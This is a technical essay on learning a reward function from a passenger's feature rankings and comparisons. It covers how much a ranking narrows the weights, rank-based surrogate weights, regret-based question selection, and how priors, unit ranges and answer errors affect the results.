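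Two regions with the same volume can have very different widths. With five features, minimum weights that add up to 0.70 leave 1/120 of the simplex, as a ranking does, but the region is only 0.43 wide, less than half the width of a ranking cell. The statement "speed matters exactly twice as much as lane keeping" leaves no volume, so it gives infinitely many bits, but the region is still √2 wide. A passenger who cares only about distance and one who cares only about heading both satisfy the statement, because both give speed and lane keeping zero weight.

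The corners of the cell also give the range of each weight. The top weight can be anything from 1/n to 1, and the weight in position j can be anything from 0 to 1/j. With five features:

| Position | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.457 | 1.00 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.257 | 0.50 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.33 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
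| 5 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.033 |

Before the ranking, each weight has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.163. The ranking reduces the standard deviation of the bottom weight by 80% but that of the top weight by only 27%, although the top weight usually has the most influence on decisions.

### How many choices a ranking settles

A ranking settles a choice between two trajectories when the running sums of their feature differences all have the same sign. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, call this cumulative dominance and trace it to a 1985 paper by Kirkwood and Sarin. Their proof rewrites the gap in reward as

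(w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

where Sₖ is the sum of the first k differences. The ranking guarantees that none of the multipliers is negative, so if all the sums are positive, the gap is too.

For random pairs of trajectories with n independent, symmetric feature differences, a ranking settles the choice in 2 × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ of pairs, by Sparre Andersen's result. Without a ranking, the choice is certain only when one trajectory is better on every feature, which happens in 2/2ⁿ of pairs.

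| Features | Settled without a ranking | Settled by a ranking | Settled by a ranking when gains and losses cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 49% | 40% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 42% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 25% | 10% |

Without a ranking, each extra feature halves the share of choices that are settled. With a ranking of n features, the share is close to 2/√(πn), so halving it takes four times as many features. The share still falls as the list grows, even though the ranking contains more bits. A ranking of ten features contains three times as many bits as a ranking of five but settles a smaller share of choices. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward is known when the lists of features differ in length.

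The last column covers pairs in which one trajectory's total advantage equals its total disadvantage, as when an engineer draws random differences and subtracts their mean. If the n differences are arranged in a circle, exactly one starting point gives running sums that never fall below zero, and exactly one gives running sums that never rise above zero. All the starting points are equally likely, so a ranking settles 2/n of these pairs.

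A planning algorithm tends to produce pairs of drives that are harder for a ranking to settle than random pairs. It discards any drive that is worse than another on every feature, so choosing between the remaining drives means gaining on some features and losing on others. In the extreme case, two drives are each the single best for different weights in the ranking cell. The ranking cannot settle the choice between them, because people who gave that same ranking can prefer different drives.

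Ordinary objects are often easier to compare. In *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, Şimşek tested this on 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport, with 3 to 21 attributes each. The task was to decide which of two objects scored higher on some outcome, using regression weights. Knowing only the signs of the weights settled 25% of pairs on average. Knowing their order as well raised this to 58%, with a range from 11% to 94%. A rule that followed the ranking when it settled the pair and guessed otherwise was 91% as accurate as the full weights, compared with 77% for a rule that used only the signs.

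When Şimşek reduced every attribute to high or low, the shares rose to 51% and 87%. Features with only two values produce many ties, and a tie can't reverse a running sum. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, a formula by Baucells and colleagues implies that the signs alone settle 44% of pairs with five features and 11% with ten, while a ranking settles 87% and 67%, respectively.

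Certainty is harder to get with more than two options, because one option has to beat all the others. Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, found that with continuous attributes, such an option is common in only a minority of choice problems.

### Choosing well without certainty

A program can often guess which option a passenger prefers even when the ranking doesn't determine it. If the feature differences are independent draws from a bell curve, the share of pairs on which two weight lists disagree is the angle between them divided by 180°. With five features, the angle between a passenger's weights and the centre of the ranking cell is typically about 14°, so a program that uses the centre chooses wrongly on about 8% of random pairs. Equal weights, the best guess before the ranking is known, are typically about 38° from the passenger's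 weights, so a program that uses them chooses wrongly on about 21%.

Decision analysts have studied the harder task of finding the best of several options. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, Barron and Barrett (1996) used a design that later studies copied. A computer draws random options and "true" weights, finds the best option under those weights, and then chooses again using weights based only on their ranking. The hit rate is the share of problems in which the two choices agree, and the value loss is the reward lost when they differ. They compared equal weights with formulas based on rank, including centroid weights, which lie at the centre of the ranking cell. All the rank formulas did surprisingly well, and centroid weights were the most accurate. Drawing the options' values from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one made no significant difference.

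Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, repeated the test with 5 to 15 criteria and 5 to 50 options, generating 5,000 random problems of each size. They compared centroid weights with three rules that look at the extremes of the ranking cell:

| Rule | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| Use centroid weights | 81% |
| Choose the option with the best worst-case value | 67% |
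| Choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss against any other | 64% |
| Choose the option with the highest midpoint between its lowest and highest values | 63% |

The other three rules do worse because a ranking cell is wide, and its extreme corners determine an option's worst case even though few weight lists lie near them. The option chosen by centroid weights was one of the two truly best options in at least 90% of problems. An analyst who kept the top three options by centroid weights for closer study would have excluded the best one about 5% of the time.

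The hit rates by problem size, which Sarabando and Dias give in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, barely follow the number of bits:

| Features | Bits in the ranking | 5 options | 10 options | 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| 10 | 21.8 | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 40.3 | 88% | 84% | 83% |

A ranking of 15 features gives 33 more bits than a ranking of five, but the hit rate is only about three percentage points higher. Most of the extra bits describe the order of features that have little weight.

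A wrong choice usually loses little value. On a scale where every option's value lies between 0 and 1, the average loss was 0.06 with five features and five options, and 0.02 with fifteen of each. These averages appear to include only the problems in which centroid weights chose wrongly, so the average over all problems is below 0.01. The largest losses were much higher, at 0.42 and 0.16.

The same simulations suggest that approximate weights reduce accuracy less than approximate feature values do. When the program had the exact weights but only the order of the options on each feature, it found the best option 77% to 81% of the time. With exact feature values and ranked weights, it did so 80% to 88% of the time. This is encouraging for robotics, because a robot can usually calculate the feature values itself.

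These tests favour centroid weights in two ways. First, the true weights are drawn uniformly from the cell, and centroid weights are the average of that distribution, but real people's weights may cluster elsewhere. Second, each option's feature values are independent of one another, so some options are good at nearly everything, whereas a planner's best trajectories would involve more trade-offs.

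As a simple model of smooth trade-offs, suppose a car can produce any combination of non-negative feature values whose squares add up to one. The best drive then has feature values proportional to the passenger's weights. If the program plans with weights at an angle θ to the true ones, the passenger loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of the best possible reward. At the typical angle of 14° for five ranked features, the loss is 3%. The worst case in the cell is a passenger with equal weights, which are 36° from the centre and give a loss of 20%.

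For small angles, halving the angle cuts the loss to a quarter. Analysts call this a flat maximum because the reward changes little near the best choice. Each further reduction in the remaining volume therefore tends to improve the drive less than the one before, even if it gives as many bits.

### Different weights, same behaviour

In many tasks, the choice of behaviour jumps from one option to another as the weights change. Each possible trajectory is the best one throughout some region of the simplex, so knowing which region contains the passenger's weights is enough to choose the best trajectory.

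Suppose the car can make only the two drives in the first example, the fast drive A and the slow drive B. If the passenger chooses B without error, 53% of the triangle remains, so the program has gained only 0.91 bits, but that is enough to determine that the car should make drive B. If the car could make thousands of drives, the program might still choose a bad one after gaining ten bits.

A program can therefore learn a great deal about the weights without improving its decisions much, as CRED did in the street-map task.

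In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight lists for a driving simulator and compared each with a fixed user's weights in two ways. The weight error was the angle between the two lists. The path error was how much worse the user would rate the resulting drive than the best possible one. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered around a few values because many different weight lists produced nearly the same drive, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

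### Choosing questions by regret

Wilde and colleagues used this observation to choose questions. They give each path a cost, a weighted sum of features in which lower is better. The regret of a path is its cost to a user divided by the cost of that user's best path. If the program plans a path that costs a user 15 when the best path would have cost 10, the regret is 1.5. The method works as follows:

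1. Draw random weight lists and plan the best path for each.
2. For each pair of lists, calculate the regret of each list's path for a user with the other list, and add the two regrets.
3. Multiply the sum by the current probabilities of both lists.
4. Show the user the two paths with the highest score, and update the probabilities after the answer.

A high score means that both weight lists are still plausible and that mistaking one for the other would result in a much worse path. Two lists that produce the same path never lead to a question, however much their weights differ. In an earlier method, the same researchers tried to rule out as many regions of weights with a common best path as possible, but that method learned slowly when each question could affect only a few regions.

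Regret was compared with information gain, as used by Bıyık and colleagues, in three simulated tasks with ten questions in each run. The simulated users made more mistakes when two paths were similar.

| Task | Weight error | Path error | Correct answers with regret | Correct answers with information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Lower with information gain | About equal | 94% | 84% |
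| Driving, more features | Little progress with either | Lower with regret | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Equally poor | Lower with regret | 99% | 99% |

With four features, choosing questions by information gain gave more accurate weights than choosing them by regret, but the resulting drives were no better. With the longer list of driving features, most runs that used regret had almost no path error after eight questions. Runs that used information gain improved little after six questions. After ten, their median path error was about 5%, but errors in the worst quarter of these runs still reached about 20%.

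The mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable. When questions were chosen by regret, nearly all runs found the best path after five questions, although the estimated weights were still far from the true ones. When questions were chosen by information gain, the average path error was still about 15%. The user's opinion of each area is a weight, but learning the weight of an area far from any sensible route can't improve the path.

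Regret questions are also easier to answer in the driving tasks, because two paths with high regret give the user very different rewards. Fewer errors make the answers more informative, since a balanced question gives about 0.67 bits when 6% of answers are wrong and about 0.37 bits when 16% are wrong. However, these tests used only simulated users, whose answers followed a model in which larger gaps in reward always make choices easier.

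The method can also take a lot of computation, because it needs the best path for every weight list it considers. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues planned paths for 200 weight lists in advance. Their planner sometimes returned poor paths, so they had to check the results against a stored collection.

### Choosing questions by what the reward will be used for

A program may need a reward function not only to find the best path but also to compare any two trajectories or predict what a person would choose. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the engineer define a good enough match by supplying an alignment function, which takes two reward functions and returns a high number if they agree in the respects that matter. The program then selects the question whose answer should produce the most agreement between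 two reward functions drawn at random from those still plausible.

A small example shows how this differs from information gain. Suppose four weight lists are equally likely. The first two lead to drive X and the last two to drive Y. Let the alignment of two lists be 1 if they lead to the same drive and 0 otherwise.

| Error-free question | Information gain | Expected alignment after the answer |
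|---|---|---|
| Separates lists 1 and 2 from lists 3 and 4 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Separates lists 1 and 3 from lists 2 and 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Both questions halve the space, so the remaining volume is the same after either one, but only the first determines the drive. After the second, one remaining list leads to X and the other leads to Y, so the drive is as uncertain as before.

Information gain is a special case of the method, in which the alignment function is the logarithm of the probability of the weights after the answer. The general method is also practical to compute, because Ellis and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the program can score every possible question with one set of sampled weight lists, without sampling again for each possible answer. Unlike the regret method, the general method doesn't require a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights.

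They tested three alignment functions. One compares the choices that two reward functions predict, and another compares how they rank a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. In each experiment, the program asked questions in one setting and then applied the reward in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
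- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon while feeding a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different model of arm.
- A program learned about writing quality from Reddit comments on veterinary questions, and then judged comments about philosophy.

The new method did better than information gain in all three, by up to 85%. In the artificial task, each alignment function did best on its own measure, as expected, but in the writing task, the function based on predicted choices also did best on the ranking measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because questions were chosen one at a time, without planning ahead.

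The design of these tests partly explains the size of the advantage. The new method could use examples from the second setting to determine which differences mattered, but information gain was calculated without any information about that setting. An engineer who doesn't know where the robot will work can't supply such examples. The answers were again simulated, and about 95% of them were correct.

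*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to demonstrations by having the program choose the starting situations from which an expert will demonstrate. Because the aim is a policy that performs well, the paper considers several rules based on regret before introducing its own, PAC-EIG. Minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising the expected return of the learned policy, because the best possible return doesn't depend on which demonstrations the program requests.

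### When the task changes

How far an estimate's planned path is from the best one in one task can predict its path error in similar tasks, although knowing the best behaviour for one task may not be enough for the next. Wilde and colleagues tested this by generating 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and measuring the errors in one driving scenario, then moving the other car to five new starting positions and planning again with the same weights. Path error in the new scenarios had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the first scenario, but only 0.28 with weight error. With the longer list of features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

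A driving style carries over well to new scenarios because features such as speed and lane keeping matter in every scenario. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance on new routes. A new route passes through different areas, and the robot may have learned nothing about the user's opinion of them.

Very accurate weights still have an advantage. In the driving test, estimates with a weight error below 0.01 produced the best path in every new scenario. An error that small puts the estimate within about 11° of the true weights, which is slightly closer than the centre of a five-feature ranking cell typically is. A ranking followed by a few well-chosen comparisons could plausibly reach that accuracy. A program that has learned only which path is best in one scenario may not choose the best path in others, because its weights may be anywhere in the region that leads to that first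 path.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a related result for agents that explore an unfamiliar environment. The analogy is loose, because these agents learn how the environment works instead of what a person wants. If the goal stays the same, seeking information for its own sake gives an agent no advantage. If an opponent can choose new goals after seeing the agent's data, the regret of an agent that explored with only particular goals in mind can grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts. General information then becomes valuable, but in some environments with S states, preparing for every goal multiplies any agent's regret by about S^(1/4) compared with a fixed goal, a factor of ten for 10,000 states.

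## How far do the figures depend on the prior, the feature scales and correct answers?

When a passenger ranks five features, a program can discard 119 of the 120 ranking cells only if it treats the ranking as certain to be correct. The figure of 1/120 also requires that every ranking was equally likely beforehand and that the passenger and the engineer have the same feature scales in mind.

### Statements with numbers depend on the prior

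A full ranking keeps the same share under every exchangeable prior without ties, but the share kept by a bound or ratio can depend on the prior. For example, "speed matters at least twice as much as lane keeping" keeps 0.333 of the simplex. If the prior is instead uniform on the part of the sphere where no weight is negative, the statement keeps 0.295. Plotted against each other, the weights of speed and lane keeping then give a point whose angle from the speed axis is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 90°. Speed has at least twice the weight when that angle is at most 26.57°, and 26.57/90 = 0.295.

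Both priors fit limits that researchers put on the weights. Merker and colleagues limit the weights to a ball, and a uniform prior over its non-negative part gives 0.295. One version of the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) caps the sum of the weights' absolute values. A uniform prior over the non-negative weights within that cap gives 0.333, the same as on the simplex.

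The table shows the share that each answer keeps with three features. It adds a third prior, sampled by dividing independent random numbers between 0 and 1 by their sum.

| Answer | Uniform on the simplex | Uniform on the sphere | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature outranks another | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Full ranking | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| One feature at least twice as important as another | 33.3% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
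| One given feature has at least half the weight | 25.0% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| No feature has more than half the weight | 25.0% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| Full ranking, each weight at least twice the next | 4.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

The second and third priors make nearly equal weights more common, so large ratios are rarer and give more bits. The difference grows with the number of features. With five features, a ranking in which each weight is at least twice the next gives 13.3 bits under the uniform simplex prior and 16.9 under independent numbers. The order alone accounts for 6.9 bits in both cases.

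### Rankings that the prior already expected

People's priorities are often predictable, and a predictable ranking gives little information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,396 people rated the importance of qualities of AI responses from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, while reflecting the person's own values averaged 54. An exchangeable prior would not account for this difference.

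Suppose an engineer knows from earlier passengers that the average weights are 0.5 for distance, 0.3 for lane keeping and 0.2 for speed. A Dirichlet prior with parameters 5, 3 and 2 has these averages. Under this prior, the ranking "distance, lane keeping, speed" has a probability of 48%, so it gives 1.05 bits instead of the 2.58 it would give if all six rankings were equally likely. The reverse ranking has a probability of 2.2% and gives 5.5 bits. On average, a ranking gives 1.95 bits.

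Whatever the prior, a strict ranking of n features gives at most log₂ n! bits on average, because entropy is highest when all the possible rankings are equally likely. The figures in the earlier tables are therefore upper limits on the information we should expect from a ranking.

A person's own uncertain estimates can also supply a prior. Jessop, in *Using imprecise estimates for weights*, asked a business school graduate to weight nine attributes of MBA programmes, with low and high estimates for every attribute except the one she ranked first. If a weight has mean e and standard deviation s, the Dirichlet parameters should add up to

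e(1 − e)/s² − 1

Different weights usually imply different totals, so Jessop averages the totals. For five features, the uniform prior has a total of 5. If the average weights were the same but each weight had a standard deviation of 0.05, the total would be 63 and the prior would be much more concentrated.

### What real weights suggest about the uniform prior

Burk and Nehring tested eight ways of turning a ranking into weights in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*. They compared the results with a large sample of weights that people had given, using straight-line distance and three other measures. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on all four. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before did equally well on three of them, and rank sum weights were generally next. Centroid weights did relatively poorly.

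These are the weights that the four formulas give to five ranked features:

| Formula | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.177 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Constant ratio of 0.716 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| Rank sum | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

Rank sum weights are proportional to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The sum reciprocal formula divides these numbers by five, adds 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 respectively, and rescales the results to sum to one.

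If real weights were spread evenly over each ranking cell, centroid weights should have been among the closest to them, because the centroid is the average of the cell. The formulas that did better all give more even weights, which suggests that the weights people state are more equal than the uniform prior predicts. If so, "at least twice as important" rules out more than two thirds of the likely weights, and a planner that uses the centre of the cell gives too much weight to the top feature.

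Simulations show how much the wrong prior can affect decisions. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, drew "true" weights in two ways and measured how often each formula found the best option:

| Features and options | Centroid, uniform prior | Sum reciprocal, uniform prior | Centroid, independent numbers | Sum reciprocal, independent numbers |
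|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90.2% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 89.1% |
| 6 and 6 | 84.8% | 83.1% | 80.1% | 85.1% |
| 9 and 9 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 76.3% | 83.0% |
| 12 and 12 | 83.4% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 81.7% |

Centroid weights come out a few points ahead when the uniform prior is right and up to eight points behind when it is wrong. Danielson and Ekenberg link each prior to a way of thinking about importance. Dividing 100 points among the features resembles the uniform prior, because each point given to one feature leaves fewer for the others. Rating each feature separately resembles the prior based on independent numbers. Kunsch and Ishizaka also found that centroid weights come first only under the model in which people divide points.

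The same people give different weights when they rate features separately than when they divide points among them. Bottomley, Doyle and Green compared the two methods in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (2000) by asking people for weights twice. Each person's two sets of weights led to the same choice between simulated options 88% of the time with separate ratings, but only 74% with points. A prior that fits one kind of question may therefore not fit the other.

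Stated weights may also be more even than the weights behind people's judgements. In *Do Ranks Suffice* (1995), students evaluated apartments described by nine attributes. All five ways of asking about importance led to better models of the students' evaluations than equal weights did, and centroid weights did modestly better than the rest. Burk and Nehring instead compared formulas with people's stated weights, so both results could hold if people spread their stated weights too evenly.

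### A change of units moves the cut

Suppose a uniform prior describes passengers' weights when speed and lane keeping both run from 0 to 1. Each feature then has the larger weight in half of the weight lists. If the engineer rescales speed to run from 0 to 0.5, the weight of speed has to double to leave the rewards unchanged. "Speed has a larger weight than lane keeping" now means that twice the old speed weight exceeds the lane-keeping weight. By the ratio formula, this is true for 2/3 of the old weight lists, and the opposite statement is true for 1/3.

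Multiplying one weight by c changes the share of reward functions in which that weight is larger from 1/2 to c/(1 + c). If an engineer measures speed in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour, its weight must be 3.6 times as large to give the same reward, so "speed has a larger weight" would keep 78% of the reward functions.

Rescaling also makes some rankings more likely than others. With three features and a doubled speed weight, each of the two rankings with speed first has a 26.7% probability, each with speed second has 13.3%, and each with speed last has 10%. A prior that is uniform in one set of units can therefore favour particular features in another.

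Fixing a range for each feature solves the problem of units. The worst value in the range becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, so a weight measures the value of going from worst to best, whatever the units were. But the weights then depend on the range. Suppose the passenger's weights are 0.5 for distance to other cars, 0.3 for lane keeping and 0.2 for speed, when distance ranges from 0 to 100 metres. In a traffic jam, distance ranges only from 0 to 20 metres. If each metre is still worth the same, the weight of distance falls to 0.1. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.17 for distance, 0.50 for lane keeping and 0.33 for speed, so distance drops from first place to last although the passenger's tastes have not changed.

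A question about importance should therefore state the range, as in "Would you rather improve the gap to other cars from 0 to 20 metres, or lane keeping from its worst to its best level?" An engineer can estimate ranges before collecting driving data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a language model propose the features and a likely minimum and maximum for each over a whole trajectory. Their program uses the ranges to invent trajectories for people or a language model to compare. It picks pairs that differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect to be easier to judge.

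### Do people take the range into account?

Experiments suggest that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with both methods they tested. Inferring weights by regression gave a smaller bias than asking people directly for ratios.

They measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they do not adjust at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists their results, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34.

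The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly and 0.62 with swing weighting, which asks about the improvement from worst to best. It was 0.63 to 0.78 when people said how much of one attribute they would trade for another. Trade-offs also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods, which fits the suspicion that stated weights are too even.

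People may answer with a familiar range in mind instead of the one in the question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) reached this conclusion in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* after finding that people barely adjusted their weights to the range. Monat reports that Beattie and Baron found no adjustment in five of six experiments. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not relate to anything they knew. A passenger might similarly use the stated range for an unfamiliar feature, such as heading error, but ignore it for speed.

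In the traffic jam, suppose the passenger imagines gaps of up to 100 metres while the engineer's feature covers only 20. When the passenger says that distance matters more than lane keeping, the engineer's weight for distance need only exceed a fifth of the weight for lane keeping. This leaves 5/6 of the simplex, so the statement gives 0.26 bits. A program that applies the statement directly to the engineer's weights keeps half the simplex and records 1 bit. Under a uniform prior, it would exclude the true weights of 40% of the passengers who say this.

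Monat illustrates the effect on decisions with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The prices of the three cars differ by at most $200, and the most expensive car is better than the cheapest on everything else. If the analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best and does not adjust the weights, the cheapest car wins by 7 points to 3. Even with weights adjusted to an index of 0.62, it wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94. With full adjustment, the most expensive car wins clearly.

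Monat instead lets people name prices they would consider excellent and terrible, and uses these as the ends of the scale. In a test with 42 people, nobody's weights then favoured the cheapest car over one that cost $100 more and was at least as good in every other way. With swing weighting over the narrow range, six people's weights did. The choices were designed to expose the weakness of narrow ranges, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. For a robot, this would mean asking passengers for their own worst and best values before asking for a ranking.

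### Allowing for a wrong ranking

Suppose the passenger's true order is distance, lane keeping and speed, but they accidentally swap the last two. A program that treats the ranking as certain then gives the true weights a probability of zero. Later answers can't raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Further correct answers can push the estimate to the edge of the wrong cell, where lane keeping and speed have equal weights, or rule out every remaining list of weights.

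A noise model prevents this by giving some probability to other rankings. Suppose there are five features, and the passenger reports the true ranking 80% of the time. Otherwise one of the four neighbouring pairs, chosen at random, is swapped. After hearing the ranking, the program gives its cell a probability of 80% and each of the four cells one swap away 5%. The information is the entropy of the reported ranking minus the uncertainty that the errors create:

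log₂ 120 − (0.72 + 0.2 × log₂ 4) = 6.91 − 1.12 = 5.8 bits

The 0.72 is the uncertainty about whether an error occurred, and the other term is the uncertainty about which pair it affected.

The average weights hardly change. The top one falls from 0.457 to 0.447, and the others rise by 0.005 or less. But the program can now correct a mistake in the ranking. It starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the top two features are in the right order. Suppose the passenger answers two separate questions in favour of the second feature, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each answer divides the odds by nine, so the probability that the features were swapped rises to 81%.

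Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, asked 1,082 American adults to rank the importance of four sources of their identity: political party, race, gender and religion. Using an extra ranking question with a known correct answer, they estimated that about 30% of respondents did not try to answer and ranked the items at random, for example by leaving them in the order shown.

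They also show that listing the items in a random order for each person makes these meaningless answers equally likely to be any of the n! rankings. This doesn't remove the errors, but it makes them easy to model. The table compares the two kinds of error for five features:

| Share of wrong or random answers | Bits if one neighbouring pair is swapped | Bits if the ranking is random |
|---|---|---|
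| 0% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 2.5 |

A random ranking loses more information because the true ranking could be any of the 120. A passenger choosing a setting for their own car has more reason to concentrate than a survey respondent, so 30% may be too high for passengers.

Swaps are also more likely where the weights are close. Under the uniform prior, the average gap between neighbouring weights falls from 0.20 at the top of a five-feature ranking to 0.05 at the bottom. If every swap in the example were between the last two features, the ranking would give 6.2 bits instead of 5.8, and the mistakes would have little effect on the reward.

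### Rankings and ratios when answers contain errors

A correct ratio gives more information than an order, but people are less likely to get a ratio exactly right. Jia, Fischer and Dyer simulated this trade-off in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) by adding random errors to judgements about weights and comparing the resulting decisions. Ratio weights did better than rank-based weights when the errors were small or moderate, and equally well when they were large. Both were much better than equal weights in every case. Of the two rank-based formulas, centroid weights did better than rank sum weights.

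They concluded that ratios are usually worth the extra effort, and that ranks are a good approximation when ratios are not. But the simulated errors were unbiased, whereas ignoring a feature's range is a systematic error that averaging several answers would not remove.

People may also be more consistent when they rank things than when they give numbers. In *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states*, 211 people ranked health states and said how many years of life they would give up to avoid them, and later did both again. The median correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.93 for rankings and 0.79 for the number of years. However, these people ranked outcomes, which may be easier than ranking the importance of features, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

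### Do people choose according to the importance they state?

People can describe their choices quite accurately in favourable conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these stated weights with weights fitted to the choices.

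The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that about 80% of pairs of attributes were in the same order in both lists, and 0.57 would mean about 69%. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants did more than infer the weights from their own behaviour.

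The choices also give reason to doubt the uniform prior and the linear reward. Around half of the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, so only the first place in their rankings is informative. Naming that attribute out of nine gives 3.2 bits, compared with 18.5 for a full ranking. Across the studies, only 40% of people used a full weighted sum, and the rest simplified their choices in some way.

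A passenger who ranks features before riding in the car has less experience to draw on than someone who has just made 100 choices. Chen and colleagues analysed a survey that is closer to the passenger's situation. People stated how important seven qualities were to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The researchers built a measure of each quality from the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not give detectably more weight to the matching measure in their ratings.

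Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured a quality by how strongly other participants had perceived it in the same model's responses. People who prioritised a quality then gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Most of the text measures corresponded only weakly to what people perceived, so the first result does not prove that people misjudge their own priorities. It does mean an engineer can't assume that "safety" in a passenger's ranking is the same as distance to other cars in the reward.

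The survey also didn't ask about response length, which had a stronger association with ratings than any other feature, with longer responses rated higher. Adding the stated priorities to a model that already predicted 65.8% of people's preferences between pairs of responses did not detectably improve it. Participants' written comments were slightly more useful. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and using such comments raised the model's accuracy by 0.13 percentage points.
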